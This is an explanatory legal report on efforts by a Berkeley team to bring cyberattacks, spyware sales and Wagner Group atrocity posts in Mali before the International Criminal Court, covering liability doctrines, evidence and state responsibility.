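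Reuters reported in June 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the ICC was investigating cyberattacks in Ukraine as possible war crimes. The Prosecutor's office published a draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes in March 2025 and the final version on December 3, 2025. These are Rome Statute crimes committed or assisted by digital means, and the office committed to treating them on an equal basis with others. The American Society of International Law described the policy as the first major one by an international prosecutor on how new technology affects its work.

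It is unclear how much the Berkeley filings contributed to these developments. In its draft, the office said it had received "several" communications about cyber-enabled crimes but did not name the senders. It specifically acknowledged two other projects: a 2021 report by a council of legal advisers, which predates the first Berkeley filing, and the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to international law and cyber operations. The final policy does not go as far as Freeman's positions on data and on loss of function without physical harm. The filings may well have helped put the subject on the office's agenda, but other lawyers were working on it too.

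No public charges against Sandworm have followed. Beefeater Fella (2026), in *The Hague’s Great Ukrainian Failure*, a personal newsletter, counted six Russians under public ICC warrants in late August 2026. Two were accused of deporting children and four of attacking infrastructure, and none had come to trial. The court can issue warrants in secret, so the absence of a public one does not prove that the investigation has stopped.

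The prospects have probably worsened since the policy came out. By October 2026 Khan was no longer Prosecutor, according to Mediazona's *Performative mail* (2026). That month the United States sanctioned the court itself, Sukhov reported in *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash* (2026). The sanctions are a particular problem for a case against Sandworm because the US government and American security companies probably hold much of the evidence.

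### Could spyware sellers be liable?

Freeman's 2025 Just Security article on spyware extended the argument from government hackers to the companies that supply them. Her proposed charge, aiding persecution, avoids some of the difficulties of the Sandworm case. Persecution is a crime against humanity, so it does not require a war. It must be part of an "attack" on civilians, which here means a series of serious crimes committed under the policy of a state or organization, so a court would not have to decide whether disabling a computer is violent.

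Prosecutors would first have to prove that the buyer committed persecution, and then that the supplier's product contributed to it. Freeman recommended that investigators preserve contracts and communications as well as forensic evidence, and trace resellers and financiers.

The hardest element to prove is likely to be the seller's state of mind. Freeman's argument rests on what executives knew, but the Rome Statute requires that someone who aids a crime act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A company that sells spyware to make money may know about the abuse and not care. Wilmshurst and colleagues thought this test would often rule out charges against technology executives, although they made an exception for companies that a dictator sets up to help carry out criminal policies.

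A different rule, which Freeman also mentioned, looks more promising. It covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and they need only know what the group intends to do. The Prosecutor's office said in its draft policy that this rule might be especially effective against people who facilitate cyber-enabled crimes. A company that sold a tool once and heard nothing more would be a poor target, but the case would be much stronger if its staff kept updating the software after learning that the police were using it to find and torture dissidents.

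ICC prosecutors would still have to find the right person to charge, because the court can try only individuals. In a spyware company, the salesperson who knows the customer, the engineer who adapts the tool and the executive who approves the contract may each know only part of what is happening. French courts, by contrast, have allowed a case against a company itself, the cement maker Lafarge, for complicity in crimes against humanity over alleged payments to the Islamic State in Syria.

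## The case against the Wagner Group in Mali

Mali's military government hired the Wagner Group in late 2021 to fight insurgents alongside its army. Wagner members and associates posted graphic images of the violence on the messaging app Telegram. In an October 2024 communication to the ICC Prosecutor, the Berkeley team used those posts, along with much other material, to argue that Wagner members should be charged with war crimes and crimes against humanity.

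Associated Press reporters saw the confidential filing and described its scope and main legal argument. Freeman is the only source for the details below about the history of the investigation, the size of the Telegram network and the advance on Kidal.

### From six countries to one

In a podcast interview, McBrien and Freeman's *Prosecuting the Sahel's War Influencers with Lindsay Freeman* (2025), Freeman explained how the team chose its target. The team was working on Russian cyberattacks in Ukraine when it began talking to groups that tracked Wagner. In fall 2022, it started a year of preliminary research, with help from law students, on Wagner's operations in Ukraine, Syria, Libya, Sudan, the Central African Republic and Mali. The ICC already had open investigations in all of these countries except Syria.

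The team then narrowed its work to Sudan, the Central African Republic and Mali, where violence against civilians had increased around gold mines after Russia invaded Ukraine. It theorized that Wagner's leaders were demanding more money because the invasion had stalled and new sanctions were coming. This theory might have supported a single case for crimes against humanity in the three countries, but the team needed a suspect linked to all three. The obvious one was Yevgeny Prigozhin, Wagner's leader, who had helped negotiate its entry into African countries and connected its fighters to the Russian government. He died in a plane crash in August 2023 along with other senior Wagner figures, and the team could not tie anyone else to the incidents it had identified in all three countries.

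Freeman later observed that Wagner's operations in Mali hardly changed after Prigozhin's death, so he may have mattered less than the team had thought. This weakens the original theory but supports a narrower case, because commanders who could run the operations without him are plausible defendants.

The team chose Mali partly because few others were investigating there. French troops had left, the government had told the UN peacekeeping mission to go, and journalists could rarely get in. Wagner had also arrived fairly recently, so the team could trace its conduct from the beginning.

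Freeman compared the work to a puzzle of 10,000 pieces. No single kind of material was enough to make a case.

| Material | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on Telegram and the Russian network VK | That an act took place, and the poster's attitude to it | Who ran the account, and often where and when someone filmed |
| Satellite images | Physical changes, such as burned buildings | Who caused them |
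| Flight and trade records | When equipment arrived and what kind it was | Who used it in a particular attack |
| Drone footage, some of it from insurgents | What fighters did when they weren't filming themselves | What happened before and after the clip |
| Leaked Wagner documents | Who commanded whom | Whether the documents are genuine and complete |
| Malian army press releases | That the army was operating in a certain place | What Wagner did there |

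Flight records can show that Russia was supplying a force, but not what the force did. C4ADS (2026) found that Russian military-linked aircraft visited Burkina Faso more often than Mali in 2025 and early 2026, and that surges in flights seemed to match events on the ground.

### The Telegram network

The people behind the 150 or more channels and accounts include current fighters, veterans, relatives, fans and local bloggers trained by Russians. According to Freeman, Prigozhin's media operation was fairly centralized, but after his death it gave way to a looser online subculture. The channel GreyZone had over 610,000 subscribers at its peak. White Uncles in Africa began in July 2022, grew quickly after it started posting more graphic material in May 2024, and had over 91,000 subscribers by June 2025. Its administrators also ran a paid channel for the worst content, which had 366 subscribers.

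Much of the material shows dead, mutilated or captive people, often with racist or mocking captions. The channels mix it with wildlife photographs, descriptions of local food and pictures of fighters relaxing. Freeman thought the posts served to frighten opponents and civilians, attract recruits and advertise Wagner to governments that wanted a force willing to ignore the laws of war. They also brought in money through subscriptions, donations, advertising and merchandise.

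Freeman gave no figure for that income, and 366 subscriptions can't have brought in much by the standards of a military company. Wagner's wider business in Mali also seems to have gone badly. The Sentry's *Mercenary Meltdown*, published in August 2025, reported that the group had apparently gone unpaid for months and failed to get access to lucrative natural resources. Wagner may have gone to Mali for profit, but status and intimidation probably explain more of the posting than profit does.

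The Associated Press's own analysis confirmed that the body parts and military uniforms in the videos were real, according to Arab News, but that does not establish who the people in uniform were. Three videos from July 2024 appear to show Malian soldiers and allied hunters, not Russians, and a Wagner-affiliated channel only reposted them. Mali's army ordered an investigation, but it is unclear whether the investigation identified anyone.

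### Can publishing the images be a war crime?

The filing covers northern and central Mali from December 2021 to July 2024. The team asked the Prosecutor to investigate killings, torture, mutilation and cannibalism, and offered the posts as part of the evidence. It also argued that publishing such images can itself be a crime. Skopeliti reported in *ICC urged to probe Russia's Wagner Group over promotion of atrocities* that nobody had made this argument to the ICC before. The argument matters most for videos like the three from July 2024, whose only known connection to Wagner is that someone linked to the group shared them.

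The Rome Statute prohibits "outrages upon personal dignity, in particular humiliating and degrading treatment." In a conflict like Mali's, prosecutors must show that the accused violated the dignity of someone who was not fighting, that most people would recognize the violation as an outrage, and that the accused knew the facts that gave the victim protection.

Many of the people in the images are dead, but that probably does not defeat the charge. A footnote in the ICC's Elements of Crimes states that victims can include dead people and need not be aware of the humiliation. Gureghian Hall's *The war crime of outrages against the personal dignity of the dead* (2025) reviewed the European cases and found that courts in Germany, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands all accepted dead victims. The courts generally protected dead fighters as well as civilians, since a dead fighter no longer takes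 part in hostilities. Some scholars disagree, and the ICC has never prosecuted such a charge over the treatment of the dead.

Proving intent is also manageable. According to Gureghian Hall, prosecutors need not prove that the accused wanted to humiliate the victim, only that he knew his conduct could. Someone who adds a joke to a picture of a corpse would have trouble denying that he knew this. Freeman suspected that many of the fighters were young and gave little thought to who else might see their posts, but that would be a weak defense.

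Proving who posted the images is the hardest part. The administrators of the White Uncles in Africa channel are anonymous, and neither the Berkeley team nor other analysts had identified them by June 2025. Analysts infer a link to Wagner from the content and, in some cases, the group's logo, which anyone can copy. The channel also shares material from subscribers, so the person who filmed an act, the person who sent the video and the person who published it may be three different people.

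European courts have usually had an easier task because the defendant was named and the images were often on his own Facebook page. In 2016, according to Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary*, a Finnish court convicted an Iraqi sergeant who had published a photo of himself with a dead fighter's severed head. The judges treated the publication as the crime because the photo did not show who had mutilated the body. The ruling is a useful precedent for Berkeley's argument, especially since Finnish courts apply the Rome Statute's wording directly. A 2023 Swedish case is even closer to a channel administrator's situation. The court convicted the defendant for posting images with a degrading comment, although it could not establish that she appeared in them.

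Other decisions are less helpful. A German court held that a man's crime was posing with human remains, not distributing the video. Dutch judges acquitted a defendant who had forwarded a picture to one person, because such a small audience did not make the act serious enough. Public channels with tens of thousands of subscribers clearly have a large enough audience, but a paid channel with 366 is less certain. In another Dutch case, appeal judges overturned a conviction over a YouTube video of fighters kicking and spitting on bodies. Gureghian Hall, who works on defense cases at the ICC, thought the judges' threshold was too high.

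In a more recent Finnish case, a court sentenced Voislav Torden, a commander of the Russian armed group Rusich, to life in prison in March 2025 for war crimes in Ukraine. The judges found, among other things, that he had taken derogatory photos of a fallen soldier and posted them online, according to *Finnish court reduces jail time for Russian war criminal*. In August 2026 an appeal court cut the sentence to 12 and a half years on three counts, Meduza's *Finnish court reduces Russian neo-Nazi Voislav Torden’s sentence* (2026) reported. Freeman had said in a mid-2025 interview that international criminal law had never produced a trial of a private military actor. That may be true of international courts, but Finland had already convicted Torden, and she described Rusich as a private military company in the same interview.

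The Prosecutor's office has moved toward Berkeley's position. Its policy on cyber-enabled crimes, released after the filing, lists publishing degrading images of protected people among the acts that may be unlawful, according to GMA Network. Still, a case about publication alone might not meet the gravity threshold. Most of the European defendants convicted of degrading the dead received two years or less, often because they had only posted images. The charge would make more sense added to a case about killings or torture.

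### The advance on Kidal

The team also proposed charging the crime against humanity of "other inhumane acts," on the theory that the posts terrorized civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal once ruled that mutilating a corpse could not be an inhumane act because the victim must be alive. The team's theory avoids this difficulty by treating the living people who saw or heard about the images as victims.

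Freeman's main example is the capture of Kidal, a northern town that rebels held until November 2023. A joint convoy of Wagner fighters and Malian soldiers took five or six weeks to get there from one of their bases. She said they committed atrocities at stops along the route and posted the results, and that people in towns ahead of them fled. By the time the convoy reached Kidal, so many residents had left that the town was easy to take. In Freeman's view, the posts gave the attackers more of an advantage than their weapons did.

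If this is right, the posts were part of the military operation as well as a record of it. But people also flee because they hear gunfire or get a call from relatives in the next town, so prosecutors would need witnesses who could say the images made them leave. Some of the channels address Russian or international audiences, so prosecutors would also have to show how Malians saw the images. People also share the material on WhatsApp.

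Some support comes from outside the team. The Fulani are a largely herding people whom both the army and jihadists have targeted. A Fulani representative told the Associated Press that videos of apparent atrocities by Malian soldiers had caused "a psychological shock" in the community and that thousands had fled abroad in fear. Experts the reporters consulted thought such videos often backfire by provoking reprisals and helping jihadists recruit.

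Intent is harder to prove here than for an outrage upon dignity, because the accused must have meant to cause great suffering or serious injury, though the harm can be mental. An administrator of White Uncles in Africa wrote that fighters must appear even more terrible in the eyes of the enemy. This is good evidence of a wish to frighten, but a defense lawyer would point out that it refers to the enemy, not civilians.

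### Should Mali or Russia answer for Wagner?

In *Who is Responsible?* (2025), Freeman and Ghahremani asked which state had a duty to stop Wagner's abuses and compensate the victims, a separate question from any commander's guilt. They applied rules drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army. It is also responsible for a private group's conduct if the state's law gives the group governmental powers, or if the state directs or controls the conduct or later adopts it as its own.

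Freeman and Ghahremani thought it unlikely that Russia was legally responsible for Wagner's conduct in Mali. Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that Russia had paid the group more than 86 billion rubles, about $1 billion. Funding is not enough, because the International Court of Justice requires proof that the state controlled the particular operation in which the abuses occurred. Russian law also bans private military companies, so it is difficult to argue that it gave Wagner official powers. Human Rights Watch's *US Lifts Sanctions on Wagner-Linked Officials in Mali* (2026) describes Wagner as operating under the Russian Defense Ministry. That would strengthen the case against Russia if someone could produce orders for specific operations.

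The link to Mali is stronger. The Malian government reportedly paid Wagner $10 million a month, and its forces fought alongside Wagner's. If Mali's contracts with Wagner lawfully gave it the power to conduct military operations, Mali could be responsible even when Wagner's commanders made their own decisions. The terms of those contracts are not public, so lawyers might instead have to prove that Mali controlled each operation.

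In 2023, Wagner fighters in Diallassagou were allegedly about to execute around thirty men against the instructions of Malian officers, until Defense Minister Sadio Camara intervened. Freeman and Ghahremani cited this as evidence of Malian control, but it also suggests that officers on the ground had little control, even if the minister did. The incident may be more useful in a criminal case, since a superior who could stop one massacre will find it harder to claim he was powerless to prevent others.

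The analysis is different for Africa Corps, which formally took over from Wagner in June 2025. By some estimates, 75 to 80 percent of its personnel came from Wagner, but it belongs to the Russian Defense Ministry, so Freeman and Ghahremani saw a strong argument that it is a Russian state organ, whatever Russia calls it. Mali might also be responsible, because two states can be responsible for the same act. Only Mali would be responsible if Russia had placed the force under Mali's exclusive control. That seems hard to reconcile with Amnesty International's description of Africa Corps as under the Kremlin's direct control, in allAfrica's *In Mali, From the Wagner Group to Africa Corps* (2026).

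A newer article, *Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* (2026), proposes a simpler test, which would make a state responsible whenever it employs a private company for work that only governments do. This would remove much of the need to prove control of each operation, and Mali, as Wagner's customer, would be the most obvious state to hold responsible. But courts have not settled the matter. In *A new court case might hold Mali responsible for the mercenaries*, Johari (2026) wrote that international law is unclear on governments that make a private company part of their own operations.

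In April 2026, three human rights organizations sued Mali at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. The Berkeley center supplied some of the documentation, according to FIDH's *Landmark case filed before African Court on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (2026). The claim covers abuses in 2022, including the massacres at Moura and Hombori, where Malian troops and Wagner allegedly killed more than 500 civilians. It is the first known case against a state for hosting and hiring private military forces. The organizations also accuse Mali of failing to protect its people and punish those responsible, so they could win in part even if the court found that Mali was not legally responsible for Wagner's acts.

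### Removing the posts

After the Associated Press and Lawfare published their articles in June 2025, Telegram closed the paid White Uncles in Africa channel. Freeman thought the company might have acted because it was making money from the channel and could itself be liable. The free channel stayed open, and its users complained that Telegram had singled them out.

Freeman favored removing such posts, even though investigators lose potential evidence when a platform deletes them. The images degrade the people in them, and she wanted to make it harder for Wagner to publish more, even if it moved to another platform. Her position fits the legal argument, because if publication is a crime, leaving the images online prolongs the harm.

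Investigators can save a channel's posts before Telegram closes it, but they cannot save records that only Telegram holds, such as payment details and logins. Those records may be the best way to identify an anonymous administrator, so Telegram would need to keep them after closing the channel. Moving posts behind a paywall, as happened with the July 2024 videos, is a poor compromise because it hides them from most investigators while someone still profits.

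### The response since 2024

The ICC told the Associated Press that it could not comment on the filing, but that it was aware of reports of massive abuses "in other parts of Mali" and was following the situation closely. The Prosecutor's office added that its investigations had focused on crimes since 2012 in the northern regions of Gao, Kidal and Timbuktu. That focus would include the advance on Kidal but suggests less attention to central Mali, where the Moura and Hombori massacres took place.

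US sanctions made it harder for the team to follow up. Freeman said in mid-2025 that she had not spoken to anyone at the court since the sanctions began, though she did not expect its staff to discuss an investigation with outsiders anyway. She did not know whether prosecutors were pursuing the case and was surprised that nothing had become public. No ICC charges against Wagner members are publicly known. Other groups have also pressed for charges, including organizations representing Tuareg and other northern victims, which made their own submission in June 2025.

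In early 2026 the United States lifted the sanctions it had imposed in 2023 on Camara and two senior air force officers for helping Wagner operate in Mali. Human Rights Watch objected that all three could be implicated in serious abuses, and linked the decision to American interest in closer security cooperation with Mali.

Mali is also leaving the ICC. It announced its withdrawal with Burkina Faso and Niger in September 2025, and the court has confirmed that the year-long process is under way, according to The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026). allAfrica's *Sahel Countries' Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) reported that Mali notified the UN on June 24, 2026. The court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed while Mali was a member, so the withdrawal does not end the case Berkeley proposed, but reaching witnesses and arresting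 suspects in Mali will probably become even harder.

The abuses have continued under Africa Corps. allAfrica's *Russian-Backed Africa Corps Implicated in Mali Civilian Deaths* (2026) reports Human Rights Watch's finding that more than 100 Africa Corps fighters, with only several Malian soldiers, raided a village in the Mopti region on July 10, 2026, and shot dead six civilians who tried to flee. allAfrica's *Amnesty Report Accuses Mali Army, Wagner Group of War Crimes* (2026) reports that in September Amnesty International documented the killing of at least 34 civilians between June 2023 and December 2025 and called on Mali to clarify who commands the foreign forces. The ICC can still investigate these killings, but new crimes by Russian fighters in Mali will generally fall outside its jurisdiction once Mali's withdrawal from the court takes effect in June 2027.
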